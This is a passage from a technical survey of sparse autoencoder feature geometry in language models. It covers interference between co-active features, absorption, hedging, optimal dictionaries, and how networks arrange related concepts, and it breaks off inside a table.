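Here ρᵢⱼ is the overlap between the two directions, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both features fire, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their activations on those inputs. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" never fire together, πᵢⱼ is zero and so is their effective interference, even if their overlap is 0.62.

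The definition comes from the squared length of the reconstruction, which Costa and Tolooshams call its energy. For two active features, this is:

‖z₁d₁ + z₂d₂‖² = z₁² + z₂² + 2ρz₁z₂

The first two terms are what each feature would contribute alone, and the last comes from their overlap. For two features of strength 1 with an overlap of 0.6, the energy is 1 + 1 + 1.2 = 3.2, so the overlap accounts for 37.5% of it. The average energy of all the features together, taken over all inputs, is the sum of their individual contributions plus twice the sum of Iᵢⱼ over all pairs.

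Positive interference is called constructive and negative interference destructive, but these names only describe how the contributions add up. For the two features above, both the correct code and the tied encoder's code have constructive interference, but the correct code reconstructs the input perfectly while the tied encoder's reconstruction is 60% too long.

Two pairs of features with equal overlap can have the same effective interference for different reasons. One pair might fire together on 10% of tokens with an average product of 1, and the other on 0.1% of tokens with an average product of 100. Costa and Tolooshams therefore report the overlap separately from the other two factors. Effective interference is proportional to plain overlap only if E[zᵢzⱼ], the average of the product over all inputs, is the same for every pair. That is very unlikely in a language model, because some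 concepts often occur together and others never do.

### What happens to features that fire together

Costa and Tolooshams used this measure to test their theory of how an encoder can handle cross-talk. They trained SAEs on 768-dimensional activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 200 million tokens. Each SAE had 16,384 features, about 40 of them active per token. They trained each of four designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) with five encoders. Four were tied to the decoder, one with no bias and the others with a learned bias, a learned gain or both. The fifth had its own weight matrix and no bias. All decoder directions had length one.

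During training, squared overlap across the whole dictionary rose, while squared effective interference fell from its peak. We should expect this if the pressure against overlap acts only on features that fire together. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that training makes the whole dictionary more orthogonal.

The average squared overlap had little room to fall because it started within 5% of its lower limit, the Welch bound. Also, with 40 of 16,384 features active on each token, an average pair fires together on about six tokens in a million, so a pressure that depends on co-activation has little effect on most pairs.

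Effective interference could have fallen because directions moved apart, but also because features started firing together less often or less strongly. Pairs that fire together often and strongly at the end of training are better evidence of whether directions moved apart. In the tied, bias-free SAEs, these pairs were concentrated near zero overlap, with some shifted towards negative values. With a bias, a gain or a separate encoder, some of these pairs kept clearly positive overlaps. The same change appeared in all four designs.

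The separate encoders did this as Costa and Tolooshams had predicted. Pairs of features that fired together often and strongly tended to have positively overlapping decoder directions, but the dot product of one feature's encoder vector with the other's decoder direction was close to zero.

Costa and Tolooshams also compared the learned biases and gains with the values their formulas predict. For biases, the average discrepancy was 0.04 to 0.05 in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs and 0.11 to 0.14 in JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. Gains showed a similar split. This test is weaker than it looks because, in a tied SAE with a bias, the cross-talk, the bias and the encoder's response to the residual add up to zero by algebra, so the discrepancy is just the response to the residual. A small discrepancy shows that the codes are close to the least-squares codes for their active features, but it doesn't independently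 confirm that training uses the bias to cancel cross-talk.

The reconstruction errors are more informative about what the tied encoder costs. These are the percentages of variance that each SAE failed to explain on 2 million held-out tokens:

| Encoder | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, no bias | 11.8 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Tied, gain | 9.1 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
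| Tied, bias | 8.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| Tied, gain and bias | 8.5 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Separate, no bias | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The encoder that forces co-active features apart reconstructs worst in every column. Adding one bias per feature closes between 82% and 98% of the gap to the separate encoder, which has 12.6 million more weights. So the strongest pressure towards orthogonality exists only in a design that reconstructs noticeably worse than the alternatives.

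### How much interference is there?

With separate encoders, constructive and destructive interference together totalled roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction energy. The net amount, constructive minus destructive, was about 15–25%. At the midpoints of these ranges, constructive interference was about a third of the energy and destructive interference about an eighth. Both would be zero if co-active features were exactly orthogonal. In the tied SAEs, sizeable positive and negative terms largely cancelled, especially with JumpReLU, so their active features weren't all orthogonal either.

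Costa and Tolooshams take the 40–50% as a sign that interference is not a small residual effect. That is true, but many tiny overlaps between random directions can add up to that much. Suppose 40 features with random directions in 768 dimensions are active at equal strength. The average absolute overlap between two of them is only 0.029, but there are 780 pairs, and their interference would add up to about 112% of the energy. If the strengths followed an exponential distribution, so that a few features dominated, the total would be about 56%.

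The positive sign of the net interference is harder to attribute to chance. If directions and active sets were both random, the net would be close to zero. A net of 15–25% means that features that fire together tend to point in similar directions. Some of this may come from the encoder, which selects features that score highly on the same activation and so are likely to point in roughly the same direction as that activation. The rest may reflect how the network arranges concepts that occur together.

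Costa and Tolooshams found similar patterns outside their main experiment. On MNIST, with 1,000 features and ten active per image, as in the Babel comparison, interference was lowest with the tied encoder and grew as they relaxed the constraints. They also examined public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M from the SAEBench benchmark. These SAEs have separate encoders and were trained with a different recipe, and they generally had even more interference than the ones Costa and Tolooshams trained.

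One limit of this evidence is that the Pythia results come from a single run per setting, except for the training curves, which average three. The amount of interference also depends on the size of the SAE, so 40–50% is not a constant of SAEs. When Costa and Tolooshams allowed more features to be active in TopK SAEs, pairs of features fired together more often but more weakly, and the net interference followed no consistent trend.

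### What is left of the orthogonality bias?

The measurements conflict less than the conclusions researchers have drawn from them, partly because a dictionary can be close to random on average while every feature has close neighbours. Suppose each of 65,536 features on Gemma has ten neighbours at an overlap of 0.35 and random overlaps with the rest. The root-mean-square overlap would rise by only 2%, from 0.0208 to 0.0213, so a measure based on the average squared overlap, such as the one in *Superposition Without Interference?*, would barely change. But the nearest-neighbour average would be at least 0.35 instead of 0.09, and μ₁(10) would be at least 3.5 instead of about 1.

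The baselines also differ. Costa and colleagues compare shallow SAEs with MP-SAE, while the baseline for the nearest-neighbour figures is random directions. The features of a shallow SAE can overlap less than those of an MP-SAE and still overlap far more than random directions do. Korznikov and colleagues didn't train an MP-SAE, so their results don't contradict Costa and colleagues' ranking.

The Pythia experiments also help to explain why, in the Babel results, the features that a shallow SAE selected for an image overlapped more than MP-SAE's. We would expect very little overlap if training pushed co-active features towards right angles, but the separate encoders of these shallow SAEs allow such features to keep positive overlaps. We therefore need not suppose, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* does, that the dictionary is nearly orthogonal and the encoder selects the wrong parts of it.

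In the standard language-model SAEs that researchers have measured, the dictionary as a whole is not nearly orthogonal. The evidence does support the narrower claims that tied encoders without a bias tend to push apart features that fire together, and that shallow SAEs trained on images learn dictionaries with less overlap than MP-SAE does.

For interpretability, the more important possibility is that SAE features overlap less than the concepts they represent, which can happen even when overlap in the dictionary is high. If a network represented "Monday" and "Tuesday" with an overlap of 0.62 and an SAE learned them with an overlap of 0.35, the learned features would be far from orthogonal by any of these measures, but the SAE would still have reduced their overlap. Duplicated or blended features could further hide this bias by raising the average overlap. Testing for it would require knowing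 the angles between the concepts themselves, which comparisons with MP-SAE or random directions can't provide.

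## How does the training objective distort features that occur together?

Some of the faults that researchers blame on shallow encoders come from the training loss, and would remain even if the encoder found the best possible code for every input. The loss rewards accurate reconstructions that use few or small activations. When concepts occur together, a dictionary with one feature per concept often doesn't minimise this loss.

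### A parent and a child

Suppose a network represents "animal" as (1, 0), and a dog adds (0, 1) to that. The activation is then (1, 1) for a dog and (1, 0) for any other animal. Two different dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly:

| Dictionary | Overlap | Code for a dog | Active features | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" (1, 0) and "what a dog adds" (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
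| "Animal" (1, 0) and "whole dog" (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty on every dog, whether the penalty counts the active features or sums their activations. Training for sparsity therefore favors overlapping features here. A search for the sparsest code would give the same result, so the encoder isn't the cause. A shallow encoder can also produce these codes exactly, using the vectors (1, −1) for "animal" and (0, 1.41) for "whole dog".

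Whether the directions should be orthogonal depends on what we mean by "dog". The right direction is (0, 1) if we mean whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals, and (0.71, 0.71) if we mean everything the network represents about a dog. Both definitions are reasonable, but the second already includes "animal", so the "animal" feature must stay off when there is a dog, or the reconstruction would overshoot. This is called feature absorption, and it means that anyone using the "animal" feature to find mentions of animals would miss all the dogs.

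Absorption also makes sibling features overlap. If the cat-specific direction is orthogonal to the other two, "whole dog" is (0.71, 0.71, 0) and "whole cat" is (0.71, 0, 0.71). These overlap by 0.5, even though the dog-specific and cat-specific directions are orthogonal and dogs and cats need never occur together. Some of the close neighbours that Korznikov and colleagues measured may be such siblings.

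### Absorption and splitting

*A is for Absorption* demonstrated the effect in 2024 with four orthogonal concepts in 50 dimensions. One concept occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. An SAE with four features and an L1 penalty recovered all four concepts when they were independent. The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts occur only alongside the common one, still on 5% of inputs. The common concept's feature kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the rarer concept was present. The rarer concept's feature combined both concepts' directions. The SAE still learned the other two concepts, which remained independent, perfectly.

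To see why training goes this way, let the child's direction be (δ, 1), scaled to length one, with δ between 0 and 1. On a dog, the child feature fires at √(1 + δ²) and the parent feature supplies the missing 1 − δ. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the sum of the activations is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. Absorption costs nothing in reconstruction here, so even a tiny penalty on activations is enough to favour it.

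Absorption does have a drawback when the strengths of the two concepts vary, because one feature can't adjust both. In another toy model, the researchers varied the strength of the parent. When both concepts were at strength 1, the child feature fired at 1.27 and the parent feature at only 0.22, which matches the formula for δ = 0.78. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its feature stopped firing. When 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, absorption was weaker, with δ at about 0.33. So absorption can occur without a strict hierarchy, but a strict hierarchy makes it worse.

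The same thing happens in language models. One SAE on Gemma 2 2B has a feature that fires on most words starting with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. Deleting the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for the right first letter, but had little effect once the researchers had removed the feature's component along the "starts with S" direction. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

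The "short" feature overlaps the "starts with S" direction by only 0.12, compared with 0.71 in the dog example. This makes sense if the word adds much more to the activation than its first letter does. When the child adds a times as much as the parent, the overlap after full absorption is 1/√(1 + a²), and absorption lowers the sum of activations by 1 + a − √(1 + a²). For equal contributions, the overlap is 0.71 and the reduction is 0.59. An overlap of 0.12 corresponds to a = 8.3 and a reduction of 0.94. The reduction therefore grows as the overlap shrinks, so a nearly orthogonal dictionary could still contain a lot of absorption.

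Feature splitting is a milder problem related to absorption. As an SAE gets wider, a general feature such as "maths" may split into "algebra" and "geometry". One Gemma SAE has separate features for words that start with a capital L and words that start with a lower-case l. Splitting is usually manageable because the specific features are easy to find and together cover the general concept. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains and appears to work.

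### Combinations of independent concepts

Composition can also occur without a hierarchy. Suppose "red" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), and the two are independent. An SAE with a spare third feature can use it to represent "red square" at (0.71, 0.71). Each red square then needs one active feature instead of two, and the sum of activations drops from 2 to 1.41, as in the dog example. The new feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "red" and "square".

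A shallow encoder can also do this. For an activation (x₁, x₂), it computes the scores x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and 1.41(x₁ + x₂ − 1), then applies a ReLU to each. Only "red" activates on a red thing, only "square" on a square thing, and only "red square" on a red square.

An SAE has a limited number of features, so using one for a combination such as "red square" leaves one fewer for other concepts. Suppose the loss is the squared error plus 0.2 times the sum of activations, and every input gets the code that minimizes it. A "red square" feature then lowers the loss by 0.107 on each red square, while a feature for a new concept of strength 1 lowers it by 0.81 each time that concept occurs. The "red square" feature lowers the total loss more if red squares are more than about 7.6 times as common as the new concept. If "red" and "square" occur independently, each on 10% of inputs, red squares make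 up 1%, so learning "red square" lowers the loss more than learning any such concept that occurs on less than 0.13% of inputs.

Adding features doesn't clearly help. If redness and squareness vary in strength, the SAE can lower the loss further by learning several "red square" features at slightly different angles. It may learn all of these before it learns the rare concept. This is one reason some researchers propose penalising overlap directly.

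### Too few features

Absorption and composition come from the sparsity term or limit. The reconstruction term causes a different fault, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, demonstrated with an SAE that has only one feature. They gave it two orthogonal concepts, both of strength 1. The first occurred on 25% of inputs, and the researchers varied how often the second occurred with and without it:

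| Second concept when the first is present | Second concept when the first is absent | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | The first concept only |
| 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second |
| 20% | 10% | The same with a weak L1 penalty, but the first only with a strong one |
| 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

We can predict the pattern by treating the feature as a switch that is on when the first concept is present. The squared error is lowest when the offset equals the average activation with the switch off, and the offset plus the feature's contribution equals the average with it on, so the contribution is the second average minus the first. Along the second concept, this difference is the first column of the table minus the second, which gives 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1.

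A perfect encoder would hedge as well. In the second row, the second concept is a child of the first. If we ignore the offset and give every input its best possible activation, the direction with the lowest squared error is proportional to (1, 0.24), not (1, 0). Chanin and colleagues found about the same ratio in the trained SAE. Tilting a single feature slightly from "animal" towards "dog" reduces the error on dogs more than it increases the error on other animals.

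To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, they added 64 new features to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old feature's decoder direction had included a component of a missing concept, it should lose that component once the concept has its own feature. They therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, compared with a control SAE given the same extra training without new features. The movement was largest in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer. It shrank as the SAEs got wider but was still above their baseline at 65,536 features, the largest size they tried.

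In one SAE, a single added feature came to fire on stylesheet links in web pages. The old feature that lost most of that direction fires on "rel", the HTML attribute these links use. This example is convincing, but the average measure is less so because its baseline is movement towards 64 random directions. Changes in the old features and the directions of the new ones probably both lie mostly where activations vary a lot, so they could line up better than chance even without hedging.

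Hedging gets worse in narrower SAEs and absorption gets worse in wider ones, so changing the width alone can't fix both. Matryoshka SAEs, whose inner dictionaries are narrow, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

### Too few active features

An SAE with a feature for every concept can still hedge if it isn't allowed to use enough of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with five orthogonal concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were present on average. One concept was positively correlated with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active features recovered all five. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and its features for the other four concepts each took on some of the concept they were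 correlated with. When the correlations were negative, they took on a negative component of it instead.

This makes the learned directions of co-occurring features overlap. If two features that should be orthogonal each include 0.3 of a third concept's direction, their cosine similarity with that direction rises to 0.29, and their cosine similarity with each other rises to 0.08. A user could easily conclude that the network represents the three concepts with similar directions, when the concepts only occur together in the data.

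In a larger test with 50 orthogonal concepts, about 11 were active on a typical input. SAEs with an average L0 of 11 recovered the concepts. At an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture of concepts, while at 18 the SAE still learned many concepts correctly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then compared the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with one that had the correct dictionary and the same L0. The trained SAE had the lower mean squared error, 2.73 compared with 4.88.

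A better encoder could lower the trained SAE's error further, but not the correct dictionary's. Because that dictionary's directions are orthogonal, keeping the largest scores already gives the best code with that many activations. At this L0, the wrong dictionary therefore does better on the training objective, and anyone who judged SAEs by their reconstruction at a given sparsity would prefer it too.

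Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to find it by computing the dot product of every decoder direction with a batch of activations. If each feature represents one concept, most of these products should be close to zero, because most concepts are absent from any given text. In SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the products became markedly larger when L0 fell below about 200. The features were also most useful for classifying texts when L0 was around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Korznikov and colleagues, and Costa and Tolooshams, also trained SAEs with an L0 below 100, so hedging may have contributed to the overlaps they measured.

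The figure of 200 is tentative. The same researchers found that the average cosine between decoder directions can also indicate the right L0 in their toy models, but the concepts in those models are orthogonal. If a real network's concepts overlap, the L0 that minimizes this cosine may not be the correct one. There may also be no single correct value. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some features seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

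### What an optimal dictionary can look like

The toy models cover particular concepts, but *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet on any data. The analysis keeps the usual squared error and L1 penalty but replaces the encoder with the best non-negative code for each input, so any remaining distortion must come from the objective.

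At a local minimum, no small change to the codes can lower the loss. This limits the angles between features, depending on when they fire. Write uⱼ = zⱼ/E[zⱼ] − 1 for feature j's activation relative to its average, so that uⱼ is −1 when the feature is off. Then for any two features i and j with overlap ρᵢⱼ,

min uⱼ ≤ −ρᵢⱼ ≤ max uⱼ

where the minimum and maximum run over the inputs on which feature i is off. (The full condition covers all features together. The list of feature i's negated overlaps with every feature must be a weighted average of the lists of u-values on those inputs.)

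Suppose two independent features each fire on 10% of inputs, always at the same strength. When a feature fires, its activation is ten times its average, so u is 9. Otherwise u is −1. Both values occur while the other feature is off, so −ρ can be anywhere from −1 to 9. An overlap is always between −1 and 1, so every angle is allowed, and the sparsity objective therefore does not generally prefer orthogonal features.

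Features that are never off together can't be strongly aligned. Suppose feature j stays at or above half its average whenever feature i is off. Then min uⱼ is at least −0.5, and the overlap can be at most 0.5. If the overlap were larger, the two features would explain much the same part of the activation, and training could lower the loss by merging them without making any activation negative.

The condition is even stricter for a parent and child. "Dog" is always off when "animal" is off, so both ends of the range are −1 and the overlap would have to be exactly 1. So no optimal dictionary has an "animal" feature that fires on every animal and a separate "dog" feature that fires only on dogs, whatever the angle between them. Absorption and splitting both avoid the problem by making the features mutually exclusive. After absorption, the "animal" feature in effect fires only on animals that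 don't have a feature of their own.

Mutually exclusive features satisfy the condition at any angle if all of them are off on at least half of the inputs. The days of the week easily meet this requirement in ordinary text, so they could keep overlaps of 0.62 or −0.90. If an SAE pushed "Monday" and "Tuesday" apart, we couldn't use this condition to attribute the change to the objective.

Dorrell also derives a condition on concepts missing from the dictionary, which implies that hedging can occur even without an encoder. If the dictionary has an "animal" feature but no feature for what is specific to dogs, the optimal "animal" direction must include some of the dog-specific direction, even if the two are orthogonal in the network.

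These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. Dorrell tested them on an SAE with 24,576 features from GPT-2 small, an older language model, checking the roughly 3,700 features that fired on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these features produced a violation on the kind of web text the SAE was trained on. The SAE was trained on layer 8, and it produced 22 violations when applied to layer 6 and 146 when applied to layer 4. French, German and computer code also produced violations. On French text, for example, a feature for foreign words in English fired so widely that it was always on when a feature for "as" and "like" fired.

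The clean result on familiar text is weaker evidence than the number of pairs, 14 million, suggests, because a single token on which the child fires without the parent can be enough for a pair to pass, and independent sparse features pass automatically. The result does show that the features tested included no strict parent-and-child pairs, as we would expect if training removes them. But absorbed features pass too, so it doesn't show whether the features match the network's concepts.

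### Very wide dictionaries and opposite features

With unlimited features, the objective would keep splitting concepts until the dictionary contained none. Suppose two features reconstruct an input as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. A single feature along this sum would give the same reconstruction with activation ‖z₁d₁ + z₂d₂‖, which is less than the combined activation z₁ + z₂ unless the two directions coincide. Dorrell therefore finds that a globally optimal dictionary can have one feature per input. Inputs can share a feature only if they lie in the same direction from the offset, and inputs close enough to the offset need none. The overlap between two features would then be the cosine between two inputs, measured from the offset.

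No SAE comes near this limit, because SAEs have far fewer features than the hundreds of millions of tokens researchers train them on. But the incentive is the same at practical widths, where an extra feature can represent a frequent combination on its own.

The objective can also produce pairs of features that point in opposite directions, with an overlap of −1. Activations in these SAEs can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions may need a feature for each. For data along a single line, Dorrell shows that one feature is enough if the L1 penalty is small and the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs. Otherwise, the best solution uses two opposite features. Other researchers have found such pairs in SAEs on Gemma 2, among features that fire on 10–50% of tokens.

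### What would a better encoder fix?

A better encoder would reduce cross-talk and select the right features more often, but it would leave the incentives behind these faults in place:

| Fault | Part of the objective | When it occurs | Effect on overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Sparsity | A concept rarely or never occurs without a more general one | The specific feature moves towards the general one |
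| Splitting | Sparsity | The SAE has features to spare | The specific features share the general concept's direction |
| Composition | Sparsity | A combination is common enough to deserve its own feature | The combined feature overlaps its parts |
| Hedging | Reconstruction | The SAE has too few features, or too few may be active | Overlap follows co-occurrence, whether positive or negative |

The encoder and the objective can have opposite effects on the overlap between features. A tied encoder without a bias pushes features apart if they fire together, while hedging, which the objective causes, gives features for co-occurring concepts a positive overlap. Hedging could therefore account for some of the constructive interference that Costa and Tolooshams measured.

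Once absorption has replaced "animal" with "whole dog" on every dog, the two features never fire together. Cross-talk in the encoder then no longer pushes them apart, as long as the sparsifier removes false activations. Their effective interference is zero, even though their overlap is 0.71. A Babel score restricted to features that fire on the same input would also exclude their overlap, so low interference among active features can be a result of absorption.

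## How do neural networks themselves arrange related concepts?

An SAE's overlapping features for related concepts are accurate only if the network's own directions for those concepts also overlap. In small networks trained on simple tasks, such directions overlap when the network has too few dimensions to keep them apart. In language models, the best evidence comes from the vectors for individual words and from a few families of concepts, such as the days of the week.

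### Toy networks

Elhage and colleagues studied this in 2022 with the kind of toy network that they had used to store five concepts in two dimensions. It compresses a list of concept strengths f into the activation Wf, where the columns of W are the concepts' directions, and then reconstructs the list as

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

As in a tied SAE, overlapping directions cause cross-talk. The researchers put the concepts into groups. In some experiments, all the concepts in a group were present or absent together, with independent strengths. In others, at most one concept in a group was present at a time. Training produced these arrangements:

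| Concepts | Dimensions | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs, each always together | 2 | The members of a pair are at right angles |
| Two pairs, each never together | 2 | The members of a pair point in opposite directions |
| Three pairs, each always together | 2 | The members of a pair are side by side |
| Two groups of ten, each always together | 10 | The members of a group are nearly orthogonal |

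The ReLU lets a network represent two mutually exclusive concepts as opposite directions in one dimension without error. If "heads" is present at strength 1, "tails" gets a score of −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. If the two concepts occurred together at equal strength, they would cancel out and the network would lose both.

Concepts that occur together interfere with each other unless their directions are at right angles. When the network has too few dimensions for this, a positive overlap does less harm than a negative one because it raises the score of a concept that is present.

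If the concepts are also common, the network may merge them into a single direction, (a + b)/√2, and lose the difference between them. With three pairs in two dimensions, all six concepts kept their own directions when each pair appeared in less than about 5% of inputs. At about 25% and above, every pair merged.

So if "related" means "occurring together", the best arrangement for related features in these networks is orthogonal, and placing them close together is a fallback. The experiments also don't explain why the days of the week would form a ring. No token is two days at once, so all pairs of days exclude each other equally, and nothing here would put "Monday" closer to "Tuesday" than to "Thursday". *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* makes a similar point about superposition in general, arguing that nearly orthogonal sets of directions aren't interchangeable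 because it matters where each direction lies.

### Words that occur together

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained the same kind of network on real text. The concepts are the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding prepositions and other very common words. Each input uses 1s and 0s to mark which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network compresses this "bag of words" to between 200 and 1,000 numbers in the main experiments, and learns to reconstruct the input with as little squared error as possible. The researchers trained it on 1.6 million inputs for 20 epochs. Because they chose the concepts themselves, they could read each concept's true direction from the weights, which nobody can do for a language model.

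Words count as occurring together here if they appear in the same passage, as "January" and "February" often do, even though they are never the same token.

When words occur together, overlap can improve the reconstruction. Suppose "Lennon" and "McCartney" always appear together, and the network gives both the same vector, with a length of 0.71. Each word then contributes 0.5 to its own score and 0.5 to the other's, so both get the correct score of 1. The cost is that if one of them ever appears alone, both will score 0.5. Prieto and colleagues call the helpful effect constructive interference. (Costa and Tolooshams use the same term for any positive overlap between active features, whether or not it helps.)

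The same thing can happen with thousands of words. Suppose the words occur together in such regular patterns that m dimensions capture all the variation in the data. The best linear network then reconstructs every word perfectly, and the interference on word i is

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ

where fᵢ is measured from its average. This is exactly the part of the word's strength that its own vector fails to supply. Real text is less regular, so some harmful interference remains, and the network uses the ReLU and a negative bias to filter it out.

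Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of a network's weights, favours shared directions. A network that relies on filtering alone needs a vector of length about 1 for every word it represents, so its squared weights add up to about 10,000 for all 10,000 words. If it instead represents the m main patterns of co-occurrence, its squared weights add up to only m, which is 1,000 in the largest of these networks. But it can then reconstruct only what those patterns explain.

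In a small test with 12 artificial months that tended to occur with their neighbours in the calendar, the network arranged the months in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it mostly used pairs of opposite directions, and with 12 it made all the months orthogonal. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues' claim that networks make features orthogonal when they have enough dimensions.

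On the Wikipedia text, the 200-dimensional network placed words near others on the same topic, and the science words formed smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The groups faded at 800 dimensions but came back when the researchers added weight decay. The groups appear in UMAP plots, which show high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. These plots show which words are neighbours, but not how much their vectors overlap.

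The 1,000-dimensional network's representations of the months formed a circle, because January appears in passages with February or December more often than with August. "Christmas" lay on December's side of the circle. No two months were orthogonal, yet a linear readout recovered them almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98.

How well the network reconstructed some words depended heavily on context. It reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when that was the only word in the input, but with an R² above 0.5 on real passages. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". Most of the vocabulary didn't work so simply. With an R² of 0.5 as the threshold, a linear readout could recover 522 words in an 800-dimensional network, and another 4,073 also needed the ReLU. The network placed some words near related ones even when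 it reconstructed them badly, with an R² below 0.3, so this placement doesn't show that a network represents a word accurately.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. They presumably also have more concepts than dimensions, and developers often train them with weight decay. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But they trained it to list all the words in its input so far, which is the bag-of-words task, while a language model learns to predict the next token. Overlap can also help this way only if both concepts are present in the same activation. When a language model processes "January", its activation may or may not retain a trace of "February" from the previous sentence.

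### Parents, children and siblings

The best-known result on hierarchies in real language models concerns their unembeddings, the vectors they use to choose the next token. A model takes the dot product of its final activation with each token's unembedding and converts the results into probabilities. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) looks for a vector that makes animal words more likely when added to the activation, but changes nothing else. This vector must have the same dot product with the unembeddings of "dog", "tiger" and every other animal word, because otherwise adding it would change their probabilities relative to one another. The paper sets the vector's length by requiring this dot product to equal the square of that length. We call this vector ℓ_animal.

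Park and colleagues then prove that

ℓ_animal ⊥ (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal)

The parent concept's vector is orthogonal to the difference between the child's vector and its own. It is also orthogonal to the difference between two children's vectors, such as ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal. The siblings' vectors form the corners of a solid called a polytope, which would be a tetrahedron for mammal, bird, reptile and fish. The researchers estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones, and found approximately the predicted geometry in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

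Costa and colleagues paraphrase this result as orthogonality between the levels of a hierarchy, with overlap allowed within a level. This is too loose, because the theorem doesn't make the child itself orthogonal to the parent. If ℓ_animal is orthogonal to the difference, its dot product with ℓ_mammal is ‖ℓ_animal‖², so the overlap between the two is

‖ℓ_animal‖ / ‖ℓ_mammal‖

This overlap is always positive. If the part that distinguishes mammals from other animals is as long as ℓ_animal, "mammal" and "animal" overlap by 0.71, the same as "animal" and "whole dog" in the absorption example. If "dog" adds another orthogonal part of the same length, it overlaps "mammal" by 0.82 and "animal" by 0.58. A dictionary with one direction per whole concept should therefore have large overlaps between levels of the hierarchy. The levels should be orthogonal only if each child feature represents just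 what the child adds to its parent.

There are also reasons to doubt that the theorem is good evidence about what networks learn. One is that Park and colleagues rescale the unembeddings before measuring angles, so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. This rescaling, called whitening, can change angles a lot. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but shrinking the first axis to a third turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. SAEs work with ordinary activations, so orthogonality after whitening doesn't imply that SAE features should be orthogonal.

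*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises a more serious problem. The researchers ran the original code on "joy" and "sadness", on categories filled with random objects, and on unembeddings from an untrained model, and found similar orthogonality in all three cases. Polytopes also appeared for the random categories and the untrained model.

We can see why with three words whose vectors a, b and c are orthogonal and of length 1 after whitening. Put them in any made-up category. Under Park and colleagues' definition, the category's vector is the average, (a + b + c)/3. A subcategory that contains only the first word has the vector a. The average has a dot product of 1/3 with a, and its own squared length is also 1/3, so it is orthogonal to the difference between them. This has nothing to do with what the words mean. The relation holds because the child's words are a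 subset of the parent's, and the positive overlap between parent and child, 0.58 here, has the same cause. (*Intricacies of Feature Geometry* uses the sum of the three vectors in its own example. The relation fails for the sum, but the argument works with the average.)

### Hierarchies in single words

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) avoids this problem in its main test by using vectors for single words, so the vector for "animal" represents the word itself, not an average over all animals. Nava and Wyart start from word2vec, an older method that derives word vectors from how often words appear near each other. In a simplified version of word2vec, the dot product of two word vectors depends only on how much more often the words occur together than expected by chance. They found that this excess falls roughly exponentially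 with the number of steps between the words in WordNet.

From this they prove that the principal components of the word vectors, the directions along which the vectors vary most, should separate broad categories before narrow ones. For a small tree of organisms, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

To test the prediction, the researchers sampled many 15-word trees from WordNet. Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembeddings matched the predicted components much better than they did after the words were shuffled. The conclusion holds with or without whitening, and the method doesn't use an SAE. I think this is the best evidence so far that a language model's vectors for related words systematically overlap.

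The overlaps may be fairly small, though. For the organism words, Nava and Wyart fit the dot product as 1.967e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps. If this curve also gives the squared length of each vector at d = 0, the implied overlaps are:

| Relation | Steps | Implied overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 1 | 0.29 |
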